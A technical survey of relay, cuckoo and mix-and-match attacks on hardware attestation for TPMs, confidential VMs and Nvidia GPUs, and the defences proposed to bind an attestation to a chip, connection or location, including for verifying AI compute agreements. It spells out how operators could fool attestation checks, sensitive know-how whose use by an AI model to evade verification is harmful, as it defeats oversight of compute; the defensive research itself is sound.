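# Relay and cuckoo attacks on hardware attestation, and how to tie an attestation to a physical chip

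## What an attestation proves and what it leaves open

In hardware attestation, a chip gives a signed statement about itself to someone who cannot inspect it. The statement, also called an attestation, covers the device's identity and the software it has loaded. The chip signs it with a private key, the attestation key, which should never leave the hardware. Laptops, cloud servers and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (the processors behind much of today's AI) support some form of attestation. Companies rely on it to decide whether to send confidential data to a machine they do not own. AI governance researchers have proposed using it to check what the owners of large AI clusters do with their chips, which is harder.

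A valid attestation shows that some genuine chip signed it, but not which physical machine the verifier is dealing with, where that machine is, or whether the work in question ran on it. This makes a relay attack possible, in which whoever controls a machine forwards the questions it receives to a device that will pass the check and returns that device's answers. Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008) gave the name "cuckoo attack" to the form in which the attacker convinces a user that a security chip the attacker controls is inside the user's own computer.

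The verifier asks for an attestation and decides whether to accept it. The operator controls the machine, its host software and its network, and may want to deceive the verifier.

### One attestation, from factory to verdict

The process starts in the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip a private key. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture, describes two ways to do this. The manufacturer can generate the key elsewhere and copy it into the chip, but must then guard both the generator and the path between them. The chip can also generate the private key itself, so that it never exists outside the chip. Either way, the manufacturer then signs an endorsement certificate over the matching public key, stating that the key belongs to a genuine device of its make. A verifier that holds the manufacturer's root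 certificate can check the key of any chip the manufacturer has certified, even one it has not encountered before.

The next stage happens every time the machine starts. A measurement is a hash of a piece of software, meaning a short value that changes if anyone alters the software. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device with three layers. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel before starting that. (Nothing measures the read-only code. For that layer the verifier takes the manufacturer's word.) The order is what makes the record useful, because each layer's hash is in place before the layer gets a chance to run. Security chips also prevent software from erasing entries afterwards. A register accepts new measurements only by folding them into the old value:

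new value = Hash(old value ‖ measurement)

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end.

Later, perhaps months later, the verifier sends a challenge. The challenge contains a nonce *n*, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted. The chip joins *n* to its recorded measurements *m* and signs the two together with its attestation key *k*:

*s* = Sign(*k*, *n* ‖ *m*)

The verifier receives *n*, *m*, *s* and the certificate, and makes four checks:

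1. The certificate leads back to the manufacturer's root, and the manufacturer has not revoked it.
2. The signature *s* is valid under the public key in the certificate.
3. The nonce in the signed statement is the one the verifier sent.
4. The measurements *m* appear on a list of approved values.

If all four succeed, the verifier knows that a holder of *k* signed *m* after *n* was created. The nonce dates only the signature, and as Birkholz and colleagues point out, the device may have collected the measurements long before it signed them.

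### Hardware that attests

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip on a computer's board. It relies on firmware and software to measure the computer, then stores those measurements in registers and signs them on request. To keep the price down, its designers protected it only against software attacks, and Parno concludes that nobody should trust a TPM that an adversary physically possesses.

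A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of the main processor that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which the processor controls access to certain regions of memory and, in many designs, also encrypts them, so that even a cloud provider's operating system cannot read them. The processor can attest to the code in the TEE.

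A confidential virtual machine extends the idea to a whole virtual machine, including the guest operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP work this way. They protect the guest from the host's software, but both companies exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the protection they promise (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*).

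GPU attestation follows the same pattern with more steps. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an outside analysis, describes them. Nvidia fuses a secret identity key into each GPU. At start-up, the GPU combines that key with measurements of its firmware to derive the attestation key, so altered firmware produces a different attestation key. The verifier, a program inside a confidential virtual machine, collects a chain of five certificates that runs from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one, and checks with an Nvidia service that every certificate in the chain is still valid. Then it fetches the signed report and compares its 64 measurement records with the values Nvidia publishes for that driver and firmware version.

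### Replay and relay

Suppose an operator O owns two machines. Machine A runs the approved software. Machine B, which O has not declared to anyone, runs something else. O gives the verifier a network address, claims that A answers there, and connects B to that address instead.

O could first try a replay attack, which means presenting an old attestation as new. On Monday, O has A answer a genuine challenge *n*₁ and keeps a copy of the answer, Sign(*k*ᴬ, *n*₁ ‖ *m*ᴬ). On Tuesday, the verifier sends *n*₂ to B, and B returns Monday's copy. The certificate is genuine, the signature is valid and the measurements are on the approved list, but the verifier rejects the statement because it contains *n*₁ instead of *n*₂. B cannot replace *n*₁ with *n*₂, because the changed statement would need a new signature made with A's key.

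On Wednesday O tries a relay instead. The verifier sends *n*₃ to B, which forwards it to A. A signs *n*₃ ‖ *m*ᴬ, as it would for any requester, and B passes the answer back to the verifier. Now all four checks succeed. The nonce is correct because A has just signed it. O has not stolen a key or broken any cryptography, and A has worked as its manufacturer intended. The relay works because nothing in the signed statement refers to B or to the path *n*₃ took. Longer nonces, stronger signature algorithms or more frequent challenges would not help, since A can answer every challenge.

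Birkholz and colleagues require evidence to be tied to the environment it describes, because otherwise a verifier may accept claims from a different environment "that may be more trustworthy". A relay attack breaks this requirement. Their document describes an architecture and leaves the method of tying evidence to its environment to individual protocols. Protocol designers are still working on this. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which concerns confidential virtual machines in data centres, ranks the relaying of requests to a separate honest machine as the primary threat to a verifier that only matches nonces and digests. *PRA-TLS* (2026) adds a step to detect requests that an attacker has relayed to another legitimate machine.

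### Three missing bindings

A binding is evidence that two things belong together. The signature in an attestation binds a nonce and a set of measurements to a key. Verifiers usually also want three bindings that the signature does not provide: key to chip, chip to place, and work to chip. Later sections cover these and the defences proposed for each.

The endorsement certificate guarantees only that the key belongs to, in Parno's words, "some TPM, not a specific TPM", so it does not supply the key-to-chip binding. A verifier can be stricter and accept only keys it knows individually. Birkholz and colleagues mention a company that admits its own laptops to its network and turns away other healthy laptops from the same maker. If the verifier keeps a record of device identities, it will notice A answering for two machines, so O needs a separate honest chip for each machine it wants to cover.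 But the verifier still has to learn which key sits in which physical machine, and if that information comes from O, then O can record A's key under B's position in the rack.

A valid signature also does not guarantee that the key is still confined to its chip. Sakurai discusses TEE.fail, an attack disclosed in 2025 in which the attacker inserts a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. On Intel's SGX and TDX, the attestation key passes through main memory, so the attacker can extract it and forge attestations. Software that holds the extracted key can then answer challenges without a genuine chip.

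Standard attestations do not show where a chip is. Rezabek and colleagues observe that the attestation of a confidential virtual machine gives no information about the operator who hosts it, so a customer cannot judge the risk of physical attack. Nvidia describes its GPU attestation service as cryptographic proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything a verified report asserts, and none of the 31 entries for each GPU in version 3.0 gives a location. The entries cover the certificates and the signature, the nonce, driver and firmware versions, the result of comparing measurements, the hardware model, a device identifier, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. The closest to a description of the GPU's surroundings is an optional entry that records its connections to the switch chips that link it to its neighbours. A verifier that needs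 a location has to get it another way, such as by timing replies, which cannot travel faster than light. The Chip Security Act in the United States also concerns the location of exported chips.

The work-to-chip binding is missing because measurements record what a device loaded but little about what it did afterward. Nvidia's list has no entry for the job a GPU is running, so A could sit idle with perfect measurements while B trains a model. Confidential virtual machines come closer because their measurements can include the application. But a verifier who knows that an approved program is running inside A still doesn't know whether that program produced the results O shows. Sakurai's attacker exploits this by running the workload on a machine he can tamper with and claiming the output came from a well-guarded one.

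### Entrusting a secret, and checking an operator

How much the missing bindings matter depends on why the verifier wants the attestation. The literature covers two settings that are easy to confuse.

Most of the literature concerns someone about to entrust a secret to a machine. Parno's user, Alice, wants to know whether she can safely read her email on a friend's computer. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only after the customer's device has passed attestation. The adversary is malware or a dishonest host trying to get the secret. Even without knowing where the chip is, the verifier can partly protect the secret by encrypting it so that only the attested chip can read it. If the attacker has relayed the challenge to an honest, intact device, only that device can read the secret, and the attacker gains little.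 To get the secret, he must relay the challenge to a device he can break open, as Parno's attacker does by keeping the remote TPM in his physical possession.

In the other setting, the operator's own conduct is being checked. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe a Prover, which may be a company or a government, that has to show a Verifier that its use of thousands of AI chips over several months follows agreed rules. Export licences raise the same problem. The United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and Baker and colleagues suggest that verified limits on how buyers use the chips could achieve the same security aims as sweeping bans, with less loss of trade. Several such proposals use attestation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes one in which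 firmware and software attestation would restrict chips to approved functions, for example by blocking training runs on more than 16 GPUs.

Encryption doesn't help the verifier here, because there is no secret to deliver. The verifier wants a true answer about the operator's machines, and O can produce a false one by relaying to A, which must be working correctly for the attack to succeed. O also owns both machines and the network between them, and can put them in the same room if distance would reveal the relay. The usual advice on physical attacks no longer applies. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may reasonably trust devices on its own premises and distrust those that others own, but when the purpose is to check an operator, every device belongs to someone else.

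Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task accordingly. The verifier must establish that the Prover's declared uses of computing power are accurate and within the rules and, separately, that there are no undeclared uses, whether on declared clusters or hidden ones. An attestation from A can contribute to the first part. B falls under the second, and A's attestations about itself can remain true for as long as B runs.

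## The cuckoo attack and the logic behind it

In Parno's account, Alice wants to know whether she can safely type a password into her computer. Nobody has tampered with the hardware, and she has a device she trusts, such as a phone or a USB fob, that can send the computer a challenge and check the signature that comes back. Even so, she cannot get a reliable answer from the computer's TPM.

### The attack

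The attacker has put malware on Alice's computer. He also keeps a second computer, perhaps on another continent, that has a genuine TPM and has loaded approved software. The malware relays the fob's challenge to that computer and returns the signed answer with the second TPM's endorsement certificate. The fob accepts both.

When Alice types her password, the malware copies it. Encrypting the password for the TPM would not protect it, because the attacker holds that TPM and can take it apart. Parno named the attack after the cuckoo, which replaces other birds' eggs with its own and leaves those birds to feed the chick.

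The fob's checks all succeed because the key does belong to a genuine TPM. To notice the swap, the fob would need the public key of the TPM in this particular computer. Parno found that the TPM specifications and the research literature had skipped this step and assumed that the user already had the key. Manufacturers usually solder the TPM to the motherboard, so there is a definite fact about which TPM is in which machine, but Alice has no way to observe it. (Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel (2019), in *simTPM*, put a TPM on a removable SIM card and so had to replace even the physical tie.)

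### Six axioms and a contradiction

Parno restates the problem in predicate logic to find out which of Alice's beliefs lets the attack in. The model has seven predicates:

- TrustedPerson(p): the user trusts person p.
- SaysSecure(p, c): person p says that computer c is physically secure.
- PhysSecure(c): computer c is physically secure.
- On(t, c): TPM t is in computer c.
- CompSaysOn(c, t): computer c reports that it contains TPM t.
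- TrustedT(t): the user trusts TPM t.
- TrustedC(c): the user trusts computer c.

Six axioms connect them. They hold for every person, TPM and computer, with ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "implies":

1. TrustedPerson(p) ∧ SaysSecure(p, c) → PhysSecure(c). If a trusted person vouches for a computer's hardware, the hardware is secure.
2. On(t, c) ∧ ¬PhysSecure(c) → ¬TrustedT(t). A TPM in a physically insecure computer deserves no trust.
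3. On(t, c) ∧ PhysSecure(c) → TrustedT(t). A TPM in a physically secure computer deserves trust.
4. On(t, c) ∧ TrustedT(t) → TrustedC(c). Trust in the TPM is enough, by way of attestation, to establish trust in the computer around it.
5. On(t, c) ∧ ¬TrustedT(t) → ¬TrustedC(c). An untrustworthy TPM makes its computer untrustworthy.
6. CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c). If a computer reports that it contains a certain TPM, then it does.

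C is Alice's computer, M is the attacker's computer, and T is the attacker's TPM. Five assumptions describe the attack. Alice trusts herself (TrustedPerson(Alice)) and says her own computer is physically secure (SaysSecure(Alice, C)). T is in the attacker's computer (On(T, M)), which is not physically secure (¬PhysSecure(M)). The malware makes Alice's computer report that it contains T (CompSaysOn(C, T)).

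One line of reasoning leads Alice to trust her computer:

- She vouches for C, so PhysSecure(C), by Axiom 1.
- C reports that it contains T, so On(T, C), by Axiom 6.
- T is therefore in a secure computer, so TrustedT(T), by Axiom 3.
- C contains a trustworthy TPM, so TrustedC(C), by Axiom 4.

Another line starts from the attacker's computer:

- T is in M, and M is not secure, so ¬TrustedT(T), by Axiom 2.
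- T is also in C, as derived above, so ¬TrustedC(C), by Axiom 5.

The axioms and assumptions together imply that Alice should both trust and distrust her computer, so at least one of them must be dropped. Parno drops Axiom 6. He treats the other five axioms, which state what people can vouch for, what a TPM withstands and what attestation achieves, as part of the problem's definition. Axiom 6 accepts a computer's own report of which TPM it contains, even though the user doesn't yet know whether to trust that computer's software. Users relied on such reports only because they had no better option. The derivation never mentions Alice's real TPM because the malware doesn't need to involve it.

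The contradiction arises only if the attacker's computer, M, is physically insecure. If M is well guarded and nobody has tampered with its TPM, as when an operator relays challenges to a compliant machine of its own, the second line of reasoning fails at its first step and there is no contradiction. Alice's axioms then consistently imply that she should trust C, which is still running malware. Axiom 6 is still false, but Alice can't discover this from the logic.

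### Why cutting the network is not enough

An obvious defense is to isolate the computer during the check so that the malware cannot contact another machine. Alice could unplug the network cables. If she cannot tell whether the wireless card is off, her fob could block the Ethernet socket and jam the wireless network. Timing the replies could also rule out help from another machine, but the TPMs of 2008 took half a second or more to sign, which is far too slow for this to work.

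Isolation is hard to achieve in practice. In *Initializing trust in smart devices via presence attestation*, Ding and Tsudik point out that malware can make a phone's radios appear to be off while leaving them on. They add that a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, is expensive and does not stop every leak.

Parno's objection is broader because it applies even to perfect isolation. None of the axioms involves a network, and the malware can get valid TPM answers without a live connection. An attacker who holds a TPM can extract its private key and give the malware that key, the matching endorsement certificate and a list of approved measurements. The malware can then sign any nonce without a network connection. Unlike a plain relay, this requires a physical attack on the attacker's own chip, so isolation still stops attackers who cannot extract a key.

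### Parno's repairs

Removing the malware would also resolve the contradiction, by making the assumption CompSaysOn(C, T) false. But Alice wanted an attestation to find out whether there was malware. Parno mentions Pioneer, a tool that looks for malware without a TPM by timing computations that run measurably slower when malware has to imitate them and hide itself. However, the computer must be disconnected from the network, and Pioneer requires detailed knowledge of its hardware that Alice is unlikely to have.

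That leaves Axiom 6. Parno replaces the computer's report with better evidence, which can take two forms. With a hardware channel, Alice connects directly to the TPM:

HwSaysOn(t, c) → On(t, c)

With a cryptographic channel, someone she trusts tells her which TPM is in the machine, and she checks signatures against that TPM's public key:

TrustedPerson(p) ∧ PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c)

The main candidates all have costs:

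| Repair | How it works | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated port | Alice plugs her fob into a connector wired straight to the TPM. | Manufacturers must agree on a new interface and build it. |
| Button | Pressing it runs signed code that connects the fob to the TPM. | It needs new hardware to start and check the code. If Alice plugs in the fob before pressing, malware can still deceive it. |
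| Barcode on the case | The manufacturer encodes a hash of the computer's identity, and Alice photographs it with her phone. | Existing computers have no barcode, the phone may itself be compromised, and on a public kiosk an attacker can cover the code. |
| Printed hash | Alice types the hash into a phone or fob. | She must copy a long string correctly, and an attacker can replace the label. |
| Trusted BIOS | Alice restarts the computer, and its start-up firmware displays the TPM's identity. | Many motherboards do not protect that firmware, and Alice cannot tell which ones do. |
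| Third-party certificate | A trusted body certifies that this TPM is in that computer. | The certificate must describe the computer unmistakably, and the third party needs another of these methods to learn the answer. |

Parno found no way to reuse an existing port, though doing so looks cheaper than adding one. A USB device cannot communicate until the host computer addresses it. A FireWire device can read and write memory addresses, but software sets which addresses lead to the TPM, and malware can change that mapping.

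He considered the dedicated port the most secure choice. It leaves Alice almost no opportunity for error, stores no secrets and needs no software updates. But he thought it unlikely to be deployed, because of its cost and the industry-wide cooperation it would require. Of the fixes he thought deployable, he preferred the printed hash to the barcode because the checking device would not need a camera.

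Ten years later, Ding and Tsudik reported that few devices had such a port, or a light wired to the security chip that could serve a similar purpose. They doubted that manufacturers would reserve a visible part of a phone for security alone. They considered printed keys workable for new devices but not for resold ones, because the previous owner may be the attacker.

All of these repairs still assume that someone Alice trusts can vouch for the hardware. A verifier checking an operator starts without that assumption. The operator can move a label or wire the port to another machine, so these repairs help only after an inspector has examined the equipment.

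### Existence and residence

In *Presence Attestation* (2017), Zhang, Ding and colleagues looked for a method that works on devices people already own. Their user has a phone or similar device whose processor can start a small piece of software and protect it from the operating system. She does not know the processor's public key, and displaying it on the screen would not help because malware could display any key.

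They divide her problem in two. Existence checking establishes that her laptop, the verifier, is communicating with some genuine security module. The laptop encrypts a random number and a new secret key *k* so that only the module can read them. The module returns a signature covering the random number and a hash of the software it has started. If the signature is valid, the laptop and that module share *k*. In a cuckoo attack, the module is in an accomplice device, but the malware still cannot read *k* on either device.

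Residence checking then determines whether the module is in the phone Alice is holding. The protected software reads something about its physical surroundings directly from the hardware and authenticates the reading with *k*. Zhang and colleagues built three versions of this check.

In the location-based version, the software reports its GPS position and Alice checks it on a map. This fails against an attacker who can fake GPS signals or has a second device nearby. In the scene-based version, Alice photographs an object of her choice and checks that the same picture appears on the laptop. The attacker can defeat this by sending the picture to a screen in front of the accomplice's camera. Zhang and colleagues hoped Alice would notice the difference in lighting and reflections, but *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik, 2020) considers it infeasible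 for an ordinary user to tell the two pictures apart.

The sight-based version measures the delay added by an attacker's extra screen. The laptop displays a random picture and the phone's camera captures it. After correction for other delays, an honest phone needs at most *d* + 2*c*, where *d* is the time a screen takes to draw a picture and *c* is the time a camera takes to deliver a frame. An attacker who has to display the picture a second time needs at least 2*d* + 2*c*. In the prototype, *d* is 16 milliseconds and *c* is 33, so an honest phone needs at most 82 milliseconds and an attacker needs at least 98.

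A faster screen on the attacker's side narrows the timing gap. Zhang and colleagues respond by repeating the exchange in both directions so that the delays add up. They calculate that this catches even an attacker with infinitely fast equipment, if the honest camera is faster than the honest screen. Their prototype did not meet this condition because its webcams were slower than its screen. Repetition does not help if the attacker has a camera in the room that can see the laptop and is wired to the accomplice device.

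Presence attestation therefore works without a new port or a printed key, but Alice must be present, and the protected software must control a camera or a GPS receiver. Zhang and colleagues note that this rules out software started by Intel's SGX, which can't control these devices. They also assume that nobody physically attacks the module. An attacker who extracted its private key could read *k* and fake the surroundings.

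### Identifying the chip in a given device

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues turned the residence question into a formal problem, root-of-trust identification. The root of trust is the component on which a device's attestations rest. A verifier picks a physical device D and receives a public key *pk*. A protocol RTI should return 1 if the root of trust in D issued *pk*, and 0 otherwise:

Pr[RTI(D, *pk*) = 1 | the root of trust in D issued *pk*] = 1 − negl(*l*)

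Pr[RTI(D, *pk*) = 1 | another root of trust issued *pk*] = negl(*l*)

Here *l* is a security parameter and negl(*l*) is an error probability of at most 1/2^*l*. The problem is difficult even though the verifier and the root of trust are both honest, because the root of trust has no information about which device it is in.

Their main example resembles checking an operator more than protecting Alice's password. The host of a confidential meeting wants proof that the participants' phones are not recording. Each phone keeps a protected log of its microphone and camera use. A dishonest participant records the meeting with one phone and presents the log of a second phone whose microphone is off.

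Connecting the phone to the host's computer by cable does not help, because malware on the phone can forward the messages it receives. The root of trust could answer only challenges that arrive through a port it has verified, but the attacker can then plug another computer into that port on the second phone and repeat the host's messages there.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues conclude that even direct channels, Parno's preferred solution, can be circumvented. Their argument works for ports whose traffic passes through software the attacker controls. But if a connector is wired only to the TPM, malware cannot intercept the challenge. The attacker would have to alter the hardware, which the paper's threat model excludes.

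Their solution is a challenge based on a human fingerprint, which a machine cannot repeat. The user places a finger on the verifier's sensor, which extracts 20 characteristic points. The verifier encodes a random challenge in the coefficients of a degree-9 polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at those points, and hides the results among 200 random decoys. It sends the mixture to the root of trust. The user then touches the sensor of the device under test, and the new reading shows which points are real. The root of trust needs ten correct points to reconstruct the polynomial, recover the challenge and sign it. A root of trust in another device has no matching fingerprint, so it cannot pick out the real points.

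With these settings the prototype almost never accepted a wrong fingerprint, but about one genuine attempt in five failed and had to be repeated. The method assumes that the attacker has not already copied the fingerprint and cannot feed false readings into the connection between the sensor and the root of trust. It also needs a person at the device, although a phone that has passed the test can then act as the verifier for others. A GPU in a server rack has no fingerprint sensor, so for AI chips the definition is more useful than the protocol.

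### Pairing with the wrong device

The same gap appears in systems without a security chip. When a user pairs two Bluetooth devices, each typically displays a six-digit code, and she confirms that the codes match. Sethi, Peltonen and Aura (2019) showed in *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* that a compromised device can use this procedure to connect her to a different device.

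Suppose Alice wants to pair her phone with a tablet that an attacker has compromised. The attacker hides a third device within radio range, gives it the tablet's name and keeps the tablet from appearing in the phone's search. Alice selects the name she expects, and her phone starts pairing with the hidden device. The attacker copies the pairing code from the hidden device to the tablet's screen. Alice sees the same code on her phone and the tablet, so she confirms. Sethi and colleagues carried out the attack with an ordinary full-screen app on the compromised device. The app received the code over a mobile connection.

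The attacker does not learn the encryption key that the two devices now share unless he also controls the hidden device. But Alice is wrong about which device her phone is connected to, so if she sends a command to erase an infected device, it may erase a healthy one instead. The connection can also continue without the compromised tablet once pairing is complete, so destroying the tablet would not break it.

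Designers of internet protocols prevent similar attacks by including each party's name in the signed messages. Sethi and colleagues explain that this does not work here because Alice identifies the tablet by seeing and touching it, and no message can contain that. Their formal model gives each physical device an identifier that the analysis can compare with Alice's intentions, but the protocol is not allowed to transmit it. An automated search of the model found five forms of the attack. In one, two honest users each try to pair a good device with a compromised one, and their two good devices end up paired to each other.

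Sethi and colleagues consider asset tracking the most practical of the remedies they discuss. The owner records each device's serial number on purchase, and during pairing each device displays the other's authenticated serial number so that Alice can compare it with the record. This implements Parno's PersonSaysOn as a database. It solves the problem for an organisation that keeps honest records of its own equipment, but a verifier who has to rely on an operator's records is again trusting the party being verified.

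### Anonymous attestation

If a chip signs its attestations with a permanent key that identifies it, anyone who sees them can track the chip's owner. To prevent this, most TPMs sign with a separate attestation key. A certificate authority issues an anonymous certificate for that key after confirming that a genuine TPM generated it. Version 1.2 of the TPM specification added Direct Anonymous Attestation, which proves that a genuine TPM produced a signature without revealing which one.

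Parno observes that neither arrangement prevents a cuckoo attack, and that the second is designed to withhold the information Alice needs. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe the consequences for systems such as Intel's SGX that use short-lived keys with group signatures. Anyone can verify that some member of the group signed, but not which member. Even if the verifier establishes that a key belongs to the chip in a given device, the result lasts only as long as that key, so the verifier has to repeat the whole identification in the next session.

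A hash printed on the case and a list of known chips are also useless if the verifier cannot link a signature to the key behind it. One compliant chip could then produce attestations for any number of machines without the verifier noticing the repetition. Nvidia's attestation reports avoid this problem because they include a device identifier. A verifier that has established which GPU is in which server can recognise that GPU later, as long as nobody moves it or copies its key.

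## Evidence combined from several machines in confidential computing

A modern server produces several attestations. The processor signs a report on each confidential virtual machine (VM), the TPM signs a record of how the server started, and each GPU signs a report on its own firmware. The server also proves its identity whenever a client opens an encrypted connection. Because these proofs use different keys and certificates, a verifier can confirm that each one is genuine without learning whether they all came from the same machine. An attacker with access to several machines can therefore take each proof from a different one.

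### Tying an attestation to a connection

Goldman, Perez and Sailer (2006) described an early version of the problem in *Linking Remote Attestation to Secure Tunnel Endpoints*. A client connects to a server over SSL, the predecessor of TLS, and then asks for a TPM attestation. The client checks one signature from the server's SSL key and another from a TPM. A compromised server can make the SSL signature itself and relay the TPM challenge to a healthy server. Sending the challenge through the encrypted connection doesn't help, because the compromised server can read it at the other end. In *A Robust Integrity Reporting Protocol for Remote Attestation*, Stumpf, Tafreschi and colleagues (2006) described the same problem as a masquerading attack, which is possible because attestation alone does not set up a secure channel.

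Goldman and colleagues proposed that the server add its SSL certificate to the measurements in its TPM. A relayed answer then contains the healthy server's certificate, and the client notices that it received a different one on the connection. This is channel binding. Confidential VMs have a more direct way to do it. The processor's signed report includes a field that the VM can fill as it likes, so the VM puts a hash of the connection's public key there:

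report data = Hash(*pk*)

The client hashes the key it received and compares the two values.

Suppose operator O again connects the verifier to machine B, and B forwards the challenge to the compliant machine A. A's report now contains the hash of A's connection key, so B cannot complete the connection without the matching private key. B can still relay the whole encrypted connection to A, but then the verifier is communicating with A's VM, and B cannot read or alter the messages. This protects a client's secret but does not establish where A is or what work it did.

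### When the connection key leaks

Channel binding assumes that only the attested machine has the connection's private key. In case an attacker copies that key, Goldman and colleagues added a certificate in which an authority states that a domain name and a TPM's attestation key belong together. An attacker who uses the stolen SSL key with his own TPM fails the check against this certificate, so they concluded that the stolen key was useless to him.

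The argument does not account for a relay to the original server. If that server is still running and answers the attacker's challenge, its TPM signs with the right attestation key and its log contains the right SSL certificate. The client accepts, although its connection ends at the attacker's machine.

Twenty years later the same weakness appeared in attested TLS, a family of protocols that combine attestation with the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which client and server agree on encryption keys. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko et al., 2026) examines designs that send the attestation during the handshake. In these designs, ordinary software inside the VM generates the TLS key, while the platform's firmware or a special enclave protects the attestation key. The processor signs whatever hash the VM supplies without checking what it represents,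 so a valid report does not prove that the VM alone holds the TLS key. An attacker with that key can relay the client's challenge to the real VM and complete the handshake in its place.

Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, an automated tool for analysing protocols, to test seven ways of binding the report to the handshake, including bindings to the client's nonces, the server's public key and several combinations. All seven allowed relays. The proposed remedy is to attest after the handshake, once the keys that protect the application's data exist, and to include a secret shared by client and server in the binding.

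The finding affected real products. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) describes the flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, on both AMD and Intel hardware. The attestation was tied to the short-lived TLS key but not to the TLS channel. According to Sardar and colleagues, the authors of a draft internet standard with a similar weakness withdrew it in July 2026, and the company Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake in September. (Their document is itself a draft by the people who found the flaws, and its severity scores for unpublished vulnerabilities are preliminary.)

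How much this matters depends on how easily a TLS key can leak. Sakurai assumes that a leak requires a physical attack, because he places bugs in the customer's own software outside the TEE's responsibility. Sardar and colleagues also consider keys that an attacker can predict, for example after a VM is cloned along with the state of its random-number generator. They mention a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could return poor random numbers while reporting success, though they do not claim that it broke any attested TLS product. Their assumption is safer for a verifier, since flaws in the software that generates and stores the TLS key can expose it.

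Another approach is to bind the attestation to a value that changes with every connection. In TLS 1.3, the server normally picks a new secret *y* and sends the client *Y* = *g*^*y*, from which the two sides derive their encryption keys. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) puts a hash of this value in the report:

*b* = H(server-role tag, group, *Y*)

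The client recomputes *b* from the *Y* it received. Since *Y* is public, this does not meet Sardar and colleagues' requirement for a shared secret. But an attacker who copies *Y* still cannot derive the encryption keys without *y*, and would have to steal a new *y* for each connection. The design relies on the approved software in the VM to generate *y* there and keep it secret.

Even with a sound binding, a client can connect to the wrong machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and a draft standard, both of which replace the server's usual certificate with an attestation. The client learns what software the server runs but loses the usual check on which server it has reached, so an attacker can divert the connection to another server. Sakurai considers this harmless if the other machine runs the same approved software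 and nobody can attack it physically. Even then, a verifier that needs to check a particular machine has reached the wrong one.

### Mixing a processor's report with another machine's TPM

*Proof of Cloud* describes a protocol for customers who send data to a service running in a confidential VM. The service operator says that the VM is in a reputable cloud data centre, where outsiders cannot attack the hardware. The processor's report does not show that the VM is there, so the protocol adds a statement from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified as its own.

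In a simple version, the verifier would send the same nonce to the processor and the TPM, then check both signatures and compare the measurements. The paper's "mix-and-match" attack defeats this. The attacker runs the VM on a machine in his possession and forwards the TPM requests to a server in the cloud. Both reports are genuine and contain the right nonce, so the verifier concludes that the VM is in the cloud, even though the attacker has physical access to the machine running it.

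Comparing measurements catches careless versions of this attack. Cloud VMs usually have a virtual TPM, a program on the host that imitates the chip and records how the VM started. Intel's TDX hardware keeps its own record in registers that the host cannot alter. The two records overlap:

| Virtual TPM registers | What they record | Intel TDX register |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The VM's firmware | MRTD |
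| 1, 7 | Firmware data and settings | RTMR[0] |
| 2–5 | Operating-system kernel and start-up parameters | RTMR[1] |
| 8–15 | Operating-system applications | RTMR[2] |

The values may not match directly because the two systems can combine measurements differently. A program inside the VM can read the TPM's event log and recalculate the values in a comparable form. If the host has forged the virtual TPM's record, the comparison reveals it. AMD's SEV-SNP records only the launch of the VM and has no equivalent of the later registers, so the protocol does not currently work on it.

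However, two machines that run identical software produce identical measurements, so an attacker who starts the same VM image on both will pass the comparison. *Proof of Cloud* acknowledges that the registers can only be used to check the software, not to identify the machine. It relies on keys and certificates for that, and their strength depends on who runs the host.

In the managed scenario, the cloud provider runs both the virtual TPM and the hypervisor, the software that hosts the VMs. The VM collects both statements and compares them. It can send the customer only a yes or no, because the TPM's certificates may reveal the cloud region. The provider could connect the VM to the wrong virtual TPM, but the paper treats relays as irrelevant here because it assumes the provider assigns the virtual TPMs correctly.

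The bare-metal scenario removes some of that trust. The service operator rents a whole server and installs its own hypervisor, which the customer has no reason to trust. The server also has a physical TPM. The protocol then builds a chain from that chip to the VM:

1. When the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor, the virtual TPM and a small attestation program into registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
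2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key and seals it to those registers, which means that the key works only while they hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the new public key.
3. The VM puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key and the verifier's nonce into its own report: *B* = SHA384(*AK* ‖ *n*).
4. The verifier checks the signatures, the nonce, the hash and the registers, and checks that the cloud provider has certified the physical TPM.

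If the operator modifies the hypervisor or the virtual TPM, registers 17 and 18 change and the sealed key stops working. If the host replaces the TPM statement with one signed by another key, the hash in the VM's report no longer matches.

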